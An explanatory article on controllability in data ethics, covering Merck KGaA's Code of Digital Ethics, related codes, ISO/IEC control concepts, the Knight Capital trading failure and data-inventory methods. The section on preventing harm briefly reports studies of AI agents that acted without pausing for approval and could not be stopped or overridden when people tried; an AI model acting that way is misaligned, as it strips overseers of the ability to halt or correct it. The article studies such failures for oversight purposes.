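# Controllability in data ethics: knowing where data is, who can reach it, and how to stop a system

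## What the principle says and where it comes from

Controllability is a principle of data ethics, the branch of applied ethics concerned with how organisations collect, combine and use data. It requires that people keep ultimate control over data and the software that works on it. An organisation that follows the principle knows what data it holds, where the data is and who can reach it, and its people can change or stop the systems that use the data. The principle covers every algorithmic system, not only artificial intelligence (AI). An algorithmic system is any software that collects or analyses data and draws conclusions or acts on them, whether it follows rules written by a programmer or patterns derived from examples by machine learning.

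Several codes contain part of this idea. The fullest statement is in the *Code of Digital Ethics* of Merck KGaA, a German science and technology company with healthcare and life science businesses. The code, in effect since May 2021, consists of 20 principles for the company's digital products and processes. Five are core principles: justice, autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and transparency. Each has three subsidiary principles. The three under non-maleficence are controllability, reliability and accountability.

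### The text of the Code

The entry on controllability is seven sentences long. A convenient test for them is a hypothetical bank's lending software, which uses an applicant's income, account history and credit file to predict whether the applicant will repay, then approves or refuses small loans without a clerk.

Controllability means that "humans always have ultimate control over data and algorithmic systems". "Ultimate" means that a person must have the final say, not that someone has to approve every decision, such as each loan. That person must be able to replace a single decision while the software keeps running (an override), change how it makes decisions, or shut it down entirely (a stop).

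Organisations that commit to the principle also know exactly what data they store, where they store it, and who has access to it. The bank's applicants have their account histories in the live database, but probably also in the nightly backups, in a copy that the analysts use for testing, and with the supplier that trained the model. To be exact, the bank has to account for every copy. The wording leaves open whether "who has access" means the people on the access list or everyone who can actually open the data, but the bank needs the second reading to control its data.

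The clause on complexity flatly prohibits organisations from using systems so complex that people cannot change them. Whether people can explain the system is a separate question. Merck KGaA offers no measure of complexity, so each organisation has to decide for itself which systems are too complex.

Stopping appears only as an example of such a change: "it should always be possible to stop algorithmic systems". The sentence does not specify who may stop a system, how fast the stop must work, or what happens to work in progress. A bank that could stop its lending software only by cutting power to the whole data centre would meet the requirement only in a literal sense.

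The company says two problems become more likely if an organisation cannot credibly guarantee control. People will be unable to prevent unintended harm, and the organisation may find it harder to obtain data in future. The entry gives no evidence for either claim and does not explain the second, but the reason is presumably trust, since customers and partners share less data with an organisation that seems to have lost track of what it already has. That also explains the word "credibly", because control that outsiders have no reason to believe in can protect against unintended harm but does not help the organisation obtain data.

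The text binds the company less clearly than its tone suggests. Merck KGaA calls the principles "a declaration of intent" where they go beyond the law, and adds that not every principle will apply to every project. The phrase "a declaration of intent" is missing from the copy of Merck KGaA's *Code of Digital Ethics* that accompanies the research paper on its making. In that copy's preamble, the company instead asserts that it has set up reliable internal mechanisms to make sure that the principles hold in the long term. Anyone judging the company by its own words therefore needs to know which copy they have. *Non Maleficence*, a lesson in a training course on the Code, moves the ban on unchangeable systems into the short guideline and specifies that a "human operator" must be able to make the change. In the lesson's story, an investment manager gets a start-up to accept controllability before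 recommending it to his boss, so the company evidently means the principle to apply to its partners too.

The Code is still in use. Merck KGaA's *Digital Ethics* web page presents it as a moral compass and as part of the company's AI governance. According to *Digital Ethics (Entity Specific)*, a chapter of the company's reporting for 2025, the Code applies across the group to employees in data science, AI and other digital fields, and is the basis of a procedure for scoring new projects. The chapter also gives a small example of the part of the principle about data. In 2025 the company's outside advisory panel reviewed the automatic recording and transcription of online meetings. It found a lack of transparency about what the recordings were for, who had access to them and how long the company kept them. In response, the company introduced a group-wide rule that recordings are automatically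 deleted after four weeks, which leaves far fewer to keep track of.

### How the company arrived at it

In January 2021 Merck KGaA announced the advisory panel, made up of academic and industry experts. Its first task was to develop a code. The company created a new panel partly because of Syntropy, a partnership with the software company Palantir that pools health data for cancer research. Sharing patient data on that scale raised questions outside the expertise of the company's existing bioethics panel.

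Becker, Nemat and colleagues (2022) drew the principles in *A Code of Digital Ethics* from existing guidelines. They gathered 117 guidelines from 2015 to 2019 that made normative statements about data or algorithmic systems: 32 from a Harvard collection, 83 from an inventory kept by the organisation AlgorithmWatch and 2 from their own web searches. Removing 15 duplicates and 60 documents from outside Europe left 42. They first listed the 29 principles and related topics named outright in these documents. They then drafted a definition of each and reread the documents for passages that expressed the same idea in other words, counting a passage only if the whole team agreed that it matched. Finally, they shortened the list by merging and removing entries. Fairness became part of equality, data collection became part of proportionality, and respect for the law moved to the preamble as an obligation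 that companies have before ethics begins. This left 20 principles, including controllability, which had kept its own name throughout.

Of the 42 documents, 17 mention controllability. Transparency leads with 39, and security has 21, accountability 16 and privacy 15.

The count shows that the idea was already in circulation. A fair share of European guideline writers had thought controllability worth including, so the company did not invent it to suit itself. The count does not show that the principle is right, or that transparency matters more than twice as much. The 17 mentions are not all independent judgements, because guideline writers read one another. The absence of the term from the other 25 documents does not amount to a rejection, since some of what it covers can appear under another heading. Becker and colleagues deliberately restricted the count to Europe to match the values of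 a European company, so their result is evidence about European documents only.

Justice and non-maleficence became core principles although they appear in 5 and 13 documents, fewer than controllability, so frequency did not determine the ranking either. The team took four of its five core principles from biomedical ethics, where Tom Beauchamp and James Childress had made them standard and the company already had experience with them. It added transparency as the fifth. Two members then independently assigned the other fifteen principles, and the whole team discussed the cases where the two disagreed.

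Controllability is placed under non-maleficence on the grounds that it reduces the "paternalistic effects" of data and algorithmic systems. Paternalism means deciding for people in their supposed interest, as lending software would if it refused someone an affordable loan to protect them from debt. The reason is a little odd, because bioethics usually treats paternalism as a violation of autonomy, and controllability could equally have been placed there. A more natural reason is the harm that the entry itself names, which is harm that people can no longer prevent.

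All six authors had ties to Merck KGaA. Three worked for the company, and three worked for idigiT, a firm it had commissioned to advise it on digital ethics. Sarah Becker, the lead author, had also been a paid consultant to Merck KGaA. They state that they acted as independent scholars and took no payment for the article, though the company paid for editorial help that included writing. These ties don't make the count wrong, and the method is open enough for others to repeat, but the paper is the company's own account of its code rather than an outside assessment.

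### The same idea in other codes

Among the guidelines that the company lists as underlying its Code are two with close relatives of the controllability entry.

Algo.Rules' *Rules for the Design of Algorithmic Systems* date from March 2019. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, and the think tank iRights.Lab coordinated the work, in which almost 500 people took part. One of the nine rules requires that a system be manageable for as long as it is in use. It must never become too complex for people to oversee and change, and if nobody can guarantee this, the system "should not be used". The company's ban on unchangeable systems clearly resembles this rule and may well come from it. The older rule is stricter because it requires oversight as well as the ability to make changes. A bank whose engineers could adjust its lending software, but could not follow its daily operation, would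 break this rule while complying with the company's ban. The rule also requires everyone involved in development and use to keep joint control of the whole system, even where several departments share the work. Algo.Rules are narrower in scope, however, since they apply only to systems with a significant effect on people's lives or on society. The nine rules also don't include a duty to be able to stop a system or to know where its data is.

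The seventh of Deutsche Telekom's *Digital Ethics Guidelines on AI*, which the telecommunications company dates to May 2018, is mainly about stopping systems. Under the title "We keep control", the company commits to being able to deactivate its AI systems at any time, and it uses the words "kill switch". It says it would rather stop a system than continue with data that someone may have manipulated, and that it can reset a system to remove false or biased data. This is more concrete than anything in the Code of Digital Ethics because it names a circumstance in which the company would use the switch. On the company's website, Fulde summarises the guideline as being continuously ready to interfere to prevent or reduce damage. Deutsche Telekom's newer page, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence*, still calls all nine guidelines binding. The data half of controllability is in the fifth guideline,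 on security, which promises a full overview of who has access to which customer data.

A Swiss code uses the word in yet another sense. Christen, Heitz and colleagues (2020), in *Code of Ethics for Data-Based Value Creation*, start from three ethical aims (avoiding harm, justice and autonomy) and add three "procedural values", one of which is control. Procedural values concern how a company reaches its aims rather than which aims it chooses. Control means that a company's internal processes for handling data are well defined and controllable, and that the company gathers the knowledge it needs to make control effective. Christen and colleagues want a company to document the sources of the data it collects and any limits on their use. When it stores data, it should record what changes as the data moves to new locations, especially the cloud, and decide in advance what to do with the data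 of former customers. The code covers rules on access under accountability, and mentions a reliable off-switch under harm avoidance, in an example about assessing the safety of AI.

The Swiss arrangement has some merit because treating control as a means keeps attention on what the control is for. A bank could have full control of lending software that discriminates, and the principle of controllability alone would give no reason to object. The Code of Digital Ethics addresses this through its other principles, but listing control alongside justice and privacy makes it easier to mistake control for an end.

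The Swiss consultancy Beyond Civic, which draws on the code of Christen and colleagues, gives "control" yet another meaning in its *Data Space Rulebook Code of Conduct* (2025). There it means the ability of people and organisations to decide about their own data, including to restrict or delete it. Comparing codes by their headings is therefore misleading, because a company may cover controllability under security and accountability, or have a section called "control" that contains hardly any of it.

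### Neighbouring principles

Five other principles in the Code of Digital Ethics are closely related to controllability, but an organisation can satisfy any of them without satisfying controllability, as the lending software shows.

Merck KGaA defines security as the protection of data and systems against attack, manipulation and unauthorised access. Even if the bank keeps every intruder out, it may not know how many copies of the account histories its own analysts have made with permission. Security and controllability both involve managing access rights, but they can also conflict. A command that lets an engineer halt the lending software from home is also useful to an attacker, so the bank has to protect that command.

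Privacy requires that applicants be able to decide what information about them others receive. The bank could control its data well, knowing where every copy of every file is and who can read it, and still violate applicants' privacy by feeding the model spending records they never agreed to share.

Traceability means knowing where data came from, how a company combined it with other data and what happened to it afterwards. A bank might trace an income figure back through two conversions to an employer's payroll file and still not know who can read the figure today. But this history is still part of what control requires. If the payroll file turns out to be wrong, the bank can correct its model only if it knows that the model used figures from that file. Much of what Christen and colleagues call control is traceability in this sense.

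Controllability is easiest to confuse with explainability, because a system that nobody understands is usually also hard to change. Explainability means that users can understand how a result came about. A bank could score its applicants with a simple table of points that any clerk can explain, yet have no control over the table because it belongs to a supplier's service that the bank can neither alter nor switch off. The bank could also use an opaque neural network that an engineer can disconnect in a second, which would give it control at least over stopping the system.

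Accountability makes a person or an organisation answerable for actions. A bank may name its head of lending, in writing and with the board's approval, as the person responsible for every automated refusal. If the head of lending can neither stop the software nor order anyone else to stop it, the appointment establishes who is to blame but doesn't give the bank control over the software.

### Operators, control points and safe states

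Codes of ethics give engineers little detail about what a controllable system looks like. *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification (TS 8200) from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines controllability as the property of an AI system that allows someone or something outside it to intervene in its functioning. Under this specification, a controllable system must be able to show its state to whoever is in charge, well enough for them to control it. It must also accept and carry out their instructions, so that its state changes.

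Only the second condition has a counterpart in the Code of Digital Ethics. The company asks for knowledge of data and power over systems, but its controllability entry does not require that anyone be able to see what a system is doing at a given moment. This gap matters for the lending software because an engineer who cannot tell that approvals have tripled overnight would not know to use the switch.

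A control point is a part of a system's interface where someone can intervene. It may be a function in the software, a physical switch or a component that receives signals. A bank's loan system might have one for changing the maximum loan, another for sending all doubtful cases to a clerk and a third for stopping all decisions.

ISO/IEC define a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Every other state is unsafe, including an uncertain one. They separate safety from success, so a system can fail at its task in a safe state or perform exactly as specified in an unsafe one. In their example, a lending system blocks a loan because it wrongly predicts that the applicant will not repay. They consider this a failure, but not evidence that the system has entered an unsafe state. The applicant might disagree. Whether a wrongful refusal is an "unwanted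 consequence" depends on who decides which consequences count, and an organisation committed to avoiding harm would have to include it. The worst case is what the specification calls an out of control state, in which the system can no longer receive or execute instructions, for instance because a connection has failed. A bank's lending software would be in this state if it continued granting loans after the engineers had lost contact with it.

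The specification calls whoever intervenes the "controller". This may be an authorised human or "another external agent", which can be a machine. An automatic cut-out that halts lending when defaults rise would qualify. It would not be enough under the Code of Digital Ethics, which gives humans ultimate control, so a person would also have to be able to overrule the cut-out.

The other reason is legal. In European data protection law, the controller is the body that decides why and how to process personal data. In the lending case, that is the bank, regardless of what its engineers can do. "Data controller" is a clearer term for that role, and "operator" is clearer for a person with the authority to change or stop a system. A bank can be the data controller for lending software even if the software runs on a supplier's machines and nobody at the bank is an operator.

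## Why losing control makes harm harder to prevent

A bank whose staff cannot stop their lending software may run it for years without hurting anyone. But if the software starts wrongly refusing applicants, the bank has fewer ways to step in. Merck KGaA asserts this link between losing control and harm in a single sentence, about harm that "human agency" cannot prevent, but does not explain how one leads to the other.

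### Four conditions for preventing a harm

To prevent a harm, someone must notice that it is happening or about to happen. They must have the means to act, such as a working switch or a file they can delete, and the authority to use those means. They also need enough time to act before the damage is complete. If any of these four conditions is missing, prevention fails. An organisation that loses track of its data, or loses control of a system, loses at least one of them and so prevents fewer of the harms that arise, even if harms start no more often than before.

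Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give a similar list for people who supervise AI in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. An effective supervisor has causal power over the system or its effects, knows enough about the situation, has self-control and has fitting intentions. Causal power is close to the means the bank needs, and it excludes "pseudo-options" such as a stop button that does nothing. Self-control includes freedom to act and attention, which a person may lose in a job as dull as watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles. The four conditions for controllability include nothing like fitting intentions, so meeting them doesn't ensure that anyone will act. A bank employee might see the wrongful refusals and have the switch, the authority and the time, but still prefer to leave the software running.

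When the bank cannot locate its data, the first thing it usually loses is the means to prevent harm. Suppose it learns that an employer's payroll file gave the wrong incomes. Staff correct the live database, but the analysts' test copy keeps the old figures, and the next version of the model learns from them. Everyone has the authority to correct that copy, but nobody knows it exists. The bank is also less likely to notice harm, because nobody watches a forgotten copy, and a thief could take it without setting off an alarm.

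Access that an organization does not know about mainly makes harm harder to notice. If the bank has forgotten that a former supplier's account still works, the account's activity looks like routine traffic in the logs. Even after someone becomes suspicious, the bank cannot revoke access it does not know about. The problem is worse when the account can change settings, because an engineer might stop the software, only for someone at the supplier to restart it.

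If the bank cannot change or stop the system, its staff may still see every refusal as the number grows. They lack the means to intervene if there is no control point, the authority if only the supplier has the right to use the control point, and the time if the only remedy is to retrain the model over three months.

Prevention doesn't always depend on someone noticing a danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes intervention as a sequence of detecting, understanding, deciding and intervening, but adds that automatic limits can act on warning signals before anyone understands the problem. Some safeguards block hazardous actions without detecting a specific danger. A cap on the size of loans, for example, works even when nobody at the bank is monitoring them. But the cap protects only against dangers its designers thought of, and someone must be able to set it and to change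 it when it turns out to be wrong. Automatic safeguards therefore let people do much of the work of prevention earlier, when they have more time, but don't make control unnecessary.

People sometimes have no time to stop a system, and sometimes they try to stop it and fail. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 failures involving AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user. In 60 of these cases, the user could see that something was wrong but had no real opportunity to stop it, either because the agent acted faster than anyone could react or because it did not pause for approval. In 42 cases, someone tried to stop the agent, override it or hand the task to a person, but did not regain control. The paper classifies only failures, so these figures do not measure how often agents fail in ordinary use.

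### A simple model

The time condition can be put as a formula:

harm = rate of harm × (time to notice + time to decide + time to stop) + harm that cannot be undone

Suppose the lending software wrongly refuses 20 applicants an hour, day and night. Staff take 48 hours to notice, 6 to decide what to do and 2 to stop the software. By then, the bank has wrongly refused 20 × 56 = 1,120 people. Halving the time to stop the software would spare 20 of them, while halving the time to notice would spare 480. A bank with these figures should spend its money on monitoring before it buys a faster way to stop the software.

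The last term covers damage that remains after the system stops. If the software has also sent customers' files to the wrong address, switching it off will not bring them back. Stopping the software quickly hardly helps with this kind of harm, so the bank has to prevent it from happening in the first place.

In the model, losing track of data or access lengthens the time to notice, and unclear authority lengthens the time to decide. Without a working control point, the time to stop has no limit, and the harm continues until the system fails on its own or has no one left to affect.

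The model assumes a constant rate of harm, but delay does more harm when the rate grows. If the rate doubles every ten minutes, the second ten minutes do twice as much harm as the first, the third four times as much and the fourth eight times as much. After 40 minutes the total is 15 times the harm of the first ten minutes, compared with four times at a constant rate, and more than half of it falls in the last ten minutes. In general, total harm is calculated by adding up the harm done at each moment until the stop (the integral of the rate over time), rather than by multiplying a single rate by time.

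The formula's other assumptions do not always hold either. Harm can have a threshold, as when a lender absorbs losses until its capital runs out and then suddenly collapses. The three periods can overlap, because staff may start to intervene while they are still working out what is wrong. Stopping the system may itself cause harm, which the formula leaves out. A mistaken intervention can also increase the rate of harm, as it did at Knight Capital.

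### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its software traded out of control for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

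The fault lay in a program called SMARS, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. SMARS still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had used a counter to detect when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

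On 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth server, the flag activated Power Peg. Because Power Peg no longer had its counter, it kept resending orders that the market had already filled. SMARS turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totalling more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of stock it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of stock it did not have.

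Knight lost an average of roughly $10 million a minute. From about 8:01 in the morning, an internal system sent 97 e-mails that named SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up in one of the firm's accounts when the market opened at 9:30, so nearly all of the 45 minutes must have been spent deciding what to do and stopping the system.

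Several things slowed the decision. The account collected positions from multiple sources, so staff could not quickly tell where they came from. It had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the trading. The monitoring screen did not display the limit, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. Most importantly, nobody had told the technology staff when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market, so they searched for the fault while SMARS kept trading. At the average rate of loss, a rule requiring them to disconnect it within five minutes would have limited the loss to about $50 million.

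That figure is only a rough guide because Knight's loss did not build up evenly. Disconnecting SMARS ended the trading but left the firm with billions of dollars in unwanted positions, and the final loss depended on the prices at which it could close them. The staff's attempts to stop the faulty trading also changed its rate during the 45 minutes.

They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which restored an earlier version that contained Power Peg. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so Power Peg started on those servers too, and the problem got worse. Going back to a version known to work must have seemed sensible, since the new code was only days old and the trouble had just begun.

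The staff had the means to change the system, and evidently the authority, but misunderstood what was wrong with it. People who notice a symptom may know enough to stop a system even when they don't know enough to repair it. Disconnecting SMARS would have worked whichever server was at fault, even if nobody knew about Power Peg. An organisation therefore has good reason to insist on being able to stop its systems even when it can also change them. The case also shows that a firm can lose control of a system that doesn't use machine learning. Programmers had written SMARS's rules, and nothing in the SEC's account suggests that it learned anything.

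### Speed and responsibility

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) rejected the assumption that people can always interfere with a machine because they made it. He accepted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine, but worried that they may do so only after it has finished its task. Similarly, a driver may react too slowly to stop a car before it hits a wall.

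Wiener also distinguished a lack of power from a lack of information by comparing two medical conditions. A paralysed patient cannot move, while a patient with ataxia may have healthy muscles but receives no reliable signals about the body's position, and so cannot stand up either. Knight's staff were like the second patient, because they could act but lacked the information to act well. Wiener's own example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner can stop the machine, which is not especially fast, but he goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere once a machine has started, they had better be sure that it has the purpose they really want.

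*The Law of Stop* (2026) analyses harmful episodes in the AI Incident Database. The odds that someone stopped the system were about three times as high for autonomous agents as for systems without agency, even after allowing for the type of harm. This counts against any claim that autonomy normally keeps people from stopping a system. It does not refute Wiener, because a stop can still come too late. People may also stop autonomous systems more often because they cannot correct each action separately.

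Losing control also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts, being free to decide and having suitable alternatives. A technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, is not to blame if it falls into a hole. With ordinary machines, the manufacturer passes control to the user through an operating manual that specifies how the machine will behave. No manual can do this for a machine that keeps learning in use, because the manufacturer cannot predict its behaviour either. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that nobody can justly be held responsible for some of the harm they do.

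The Code's ban on unchangeable systems adopts the option that Matthias dismissed, but only for some machines. A bank might be able to retrain or disconnect a learning system and still be unable to predict what it will do tomorrow, so the ban would only narrow the gap.

People who lack control also seem to feel less responsible. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a system and a drone crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. The experiment concerns felt rather than actual responsibility, but the feeling matters for prevention because an employee who doubts that intervening makes a difference has less reason to keep watching.

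*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a handbook chapter, argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that a gap need not be a problem if they do. An obvious reply to Matthias is that somebody chose to use the unpredictable machine. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely by the time of the crash, but is still responsible because of the earlier decision to drink.

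Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, build this idea into their definition of control. They wrote mainly about weapons but intend the theory to apply more widely. They set two conditions for control, because a person who is merely present may do no more than press a button whenever a light goes on. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it. An image classifier that recognises wolves by the snow in the background fails this test, however good its results, because it would call a husky in the snow a wolf. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

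SMARS failed the first condition. It was trading to fill customers' orders, and another part of Knight's software had recorded that the orders were filled, but this information never reached SMARS.

The tracing condition can reveal a gap in control that an organisation chart doesn't show. Suppose the developers of a weapon know its limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody then both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for it, as control requires. The same could happen between a bank's lending managers and the supplier of its software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stress that tracing ensures somebody is able and motivated to prevent harm, as well as identifying who is to blame afterwards.

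Their account is more demanding than the Code of Digital Ethics. In some cases a working switch would satisfy the Code, but they would ask whether anyone understood the system well enough to use the switch. Their account also covers systems that are too fast for anyone to supervise. People can control such a system through its design and the limits on its use if they make the important decisions before it starts, as Wiener suggested.

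### Does control reduce paternalism?

Spiekermann and Pallas (2006), in *Technology paternalism*, clarify the "paternalistic effects" that the Code expects controllability to reduce. They worry that people in automated surroundings may become subject to machines' autonomous actions. *Technology paternalism, ubicomp and the role of exceptions* (2008), a blog post on their work, mentions their example of a car that beeps when a seat belt is unfastened. Their remedies include a general "right for the last word".

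Whether the Code's claim follows depends on who has final control over the system. Drivers are less subject to a car if they can silence it themselves, but not if only the manufacturer can. The Code gives ultimate control to "humans", who in the controllability entry are in practice the organisation's own people. When lending software refuses a loan for the applicant's own good, the bank can change the software, but that gives the applicant no say.

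Paternalism can also come from the employer rather than the machine. *Ubiquitous technologies, cultural logics and paternalism in industrial workplaces* draws on fieldwork in British road maintenance and construction, and finds that paternalistic talk of health and safety is central to justifying the introduction of monitoring technology. An employer with full control of such technology could use it to be more paternalistic.

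The best defence of the Code is that software applies its rule to everyone, whereas a clerk with an override can listen and make an exception. If nobody can change the software, even a bank that regrets its paternalism has to continue it. This supports the claim that an organisation's control makes it possible to reduce paternalism, which is weaker than the Code's claim. To reduce it, the bank must give applicants a way to influence the decision. The Code provides for something like this under its interactivity principle, which covers channels for raising concerns and settings that users can adjust.

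### Whom does control protect?

A more serious objection is that controllability may protect only the organisation's power over the people affected. A bank in full control of its lending software will probably stop it quickly if defaults rise, because defaults cost the bank money. It will probably act more slowly if the software refuses good applicants, because most of the harm falls on them. Controllability doesn't change this incentive. Knowing more about where data is can even make matters worse, because a bank that can find every file on an applicant can also combine the files to learn more about that person.

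Knight's failure shows that an organisation can see its own losses more easily than the losses it causes others. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading, and some other traders received worse prices as a result. The SEC's order describes staff watching the positions in Knight's own account, but does not suggest that they were also watching the effects on anyone else.

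Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven regard control as necessary for a good outcome but not sufficient. In their theory, a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack may have meaningful human control over it. Sterz and colleagues add a requirement for fitting intentions, which no switch or inventory can provide.

People are even worse off when an organisation has no control over its data or software. A bank that cannot find an applicant's data cannot correct it, even if it wants to or a court orders it to, and if it cannot stop its software, it cannot comply with a regulator's order to do so. Control also removes an excuse, because on Matthias's principle it would be unfair to blame the bank for what it could not influence. A bank that can intervene therefore has more to answer for when it does not.

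This reply succeeds only if someone can hold the bank accountable. If applicants can complain and a regulator can give orders, they can use the bank's control over its software to protect applicants. Otherwise, the objection stands, and greater control mostly gives the bank more power.

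## Finding out what data is stored where

The bank needs a data inventory to correct every copy of the wrong incomes from the employer's payroll file. The inventory records what data the bank holds, where it is, what it is for and who is responsible for it. Each entry describes a store, which is any place where data remains after someone has finished using it, such as a database, shared folder, mailbox, backup tape or cloud account.

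Employees can explain why a data store exists, but they forget some stores and never knew about others. Scanning software finds forgotten stores, but only on systems that someone has connected it to. Tracing the flow of data can lead to stores that both employees and scanners missed, if there is a record of where the data went. The bank needs all three methods, and it makes sense to begin by interviewing employees, because interviews are easy to start and help the technical staff decide where to scan and trace.

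### Setting the scope and asking the owners

The bank first has to decide which subsidiaries, countries and suppliers the inventory will cover, and in how much detail. A list of databases is enough to show where the account histories are, but to correct a recorded income, somebody has to know which column of which table holds it. A workable compromise is to list every store briefly, and to list individual columns only for personal data and anything that feeds the lending software. The bank should also write down what it has left out. Otherwise, someone who searches the inventory for a store in Poland and finds nothing might wrongly conclude that there isn't one.

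A data inventory can easily leave out data that the bank produces itself. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) distinguish seven states of information: collected, retrieved, transformed, inferred, generated, remembered and acted upon. They think traditional data governance covers only the first. The list is their own working vocabulary, not an established classification, but it helps check what an inventory should cover. For example, an applicant's risk score is inferred data, so an inventory of only what customers provided would omit it. Trained models may also contain personal data, although locating it inside them is a different kind of problem.

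Interviews work better when the interviewer asks employees to describe how they do their work. An employee who is asked to list databases will leave out a spreadsheet of doubtful loan applications, but will mention opening it every Monday when describing what happens to an application from its arrival to the archive. The interviewer can then ask what else the team saves, whom it sends files to and which files it would miss if they disappeared.

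Each store also needs an owner, who decides what the data is for and can order its deletion. The owner is rarely the technician who runs the server. Owners supply facts that software can't detect, such as what a store is for and why it is kept, but they may forget some facts and be too embarrassed to report others. Staff who made an unofficial copy to get round a slow system will keep quiet about it if they expect a reprimand, so the bank does better to promise not to reprimand them for copies they report.

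### Scanning the stores

Scanning consists of finding the data stores and finding out what each one contains, two jobs that people often confuse. Finding the stores means going through network addresses, the bank's cloud accounts and the list of machines that back themselves up. Invoices are also useful, since a team that signed up for an online survey tool without telling anyone has usually claimed the cost back.

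The scanning software identifies the contents of data by looking for patterns. International bank account numbers are easy to recognise because they contain check digits, which let the software tell a real account number from a random string of the same length. An income is just a number, so the software has to rely on the column's heading or the values around it, and it will miss some incomes and mislabel other numbers as incomes.

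Scanners often read only a sample of each table to save time. This works for a column full of account numbers but can miss rare entries. If clerks have typed health details into one in every thousand free-text notes, a random sample of 1,000 notes will miss all of them about 37 per cent of the time (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37). Scanners can also miss data in encrypted files, scanned letters and disconnected laptops. An empty result is therefore weak evidence unless the bank also knows what the scanner could read.

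### Tracing data through code and logs

A scan can show that a table contains incomes, but not that they came from a faulty payroll file. Finding that out requires data lineage, a record of the data's path from its source through every copy and transformation.

Much of this path is visible in the instructions that programs send to databases, usually in the query language SQL. *LINEAGEX* (2025) describes a tool that reads a set of these queries and draws a graph of which columns feed which others, without connecting to the database. The paper starts from a common problem in large companies, where teams pass data to one another but know little about one another's work. At the bank, one query might divide the annual income in the payroll table by twelve and store the result as "monthly income" in a table for the lending model. The graph would then have an arrow from the annual income column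 to the monthly income column. Someone could follow the arrows forward from the payroll table to find everything that a wrong income could have affected, or back from a suspicious figure to find its source. Lineage between whole tables would be easier to collect, but it would mark every column in the lending table as possibly affected, including those unrelated to income.

Checking both program code and logs catches more than checking either alone. The code shows what a system can do, including an annual export that hasn't run yet. What the system actually did, including one-off queries that an analyst typed by hand, is recorded in the logs, but only for as long as the bank keeps those logs.

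Records of where data has gone tend to break off when it moves from one kind of software to another. An analyst may take incomes from the database, clean them in one program library and train a model in a second, and each library may record its own steps or none. *Learning Lineage Constraints for Data Science Operations* (2025) proposes a common format to connect these steps. When nobody can inspect how an operation works, the paper suggests learning from repeated calls how its output depends on its input. If each row of output has always depended on the matching row of input, the system assumes the same for the next call. The paper presents this as a vision. Links inferred this way are guesses, and an inventory should label them as such.

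It is easier to record the path data takes while the data is moving. Christen and colleagues give an example in the Swiss code of a company that attaches a description to each dataset it uses for customer forecasts, stating where the data came from, when analysts or model builders received it and what restrictions apply to its use. Such labels take little effort to add to new datasets, but they help only if they stay with the data when it is copied, and they are lost when an analyst pastes two columns into a spreadsheet.

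### Listing the copies

Once the bank has listed its main data stores and flows, it can check what copies each one leaves. Backups are the obvious example, and restoring them can bring back old errors. If staff correct an income figure today and restore last week's backup tomorrow, the wrong figure returns. The bank therefore needs a list of corrections and deletions to repeat after every restoration.

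Logs can hold more data than technicians expect, because software that crashes on a loan application may write the whole application into its error log. Test systems often hold real customer data, since invented data rarely reproduces the oddities that cause faults. Spreadsheets and e-mail attachments multiply fastest. The bank may only be able to record which teams export what, because a list of individual files would be out of date within a day.

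Suppliers and their subcontractors also hold copies of the data. The bank should ask each supplier where it keeps the live data and the backups, who it passes data to, and what happens to all the data when the contract ends. The bank cannot scan most of these places itself, so it should record the answers in the inventory as dated statements from the supplier.

### Reconciling the lists and keeping them current

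By now the bank has several lists that don't match. The same database may appear as "Lending archive" in an interview and as a string of numbers in a scan, so staff have to match entries by a stable identifier, such as a server address or account number. The entries that remain unmatched are the most useful. A store without an owner may be left over from a finished project. If a store appears in an interview but not in a scan, the owner may remember something that no longer exists, or the scanner may lack access to it. A column whose data is sent to an address found in neither the interviews nor the scan needs attention first.

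The record for each store should contain at least the following. The examples describe the analysts' test copy, which kept the wrong incomes.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Name and stable identifier | Lending test database, with its server address |
| Contents | Names, incomes, account histories, risk scores |
| People concerned | Loan applicants since 2021 |
| Purpose | Testing new versions of the lending model |
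| Owner | Head of credit analysis |
| Location | A supplier's data centre in Frankfurt; backups in Dublin |
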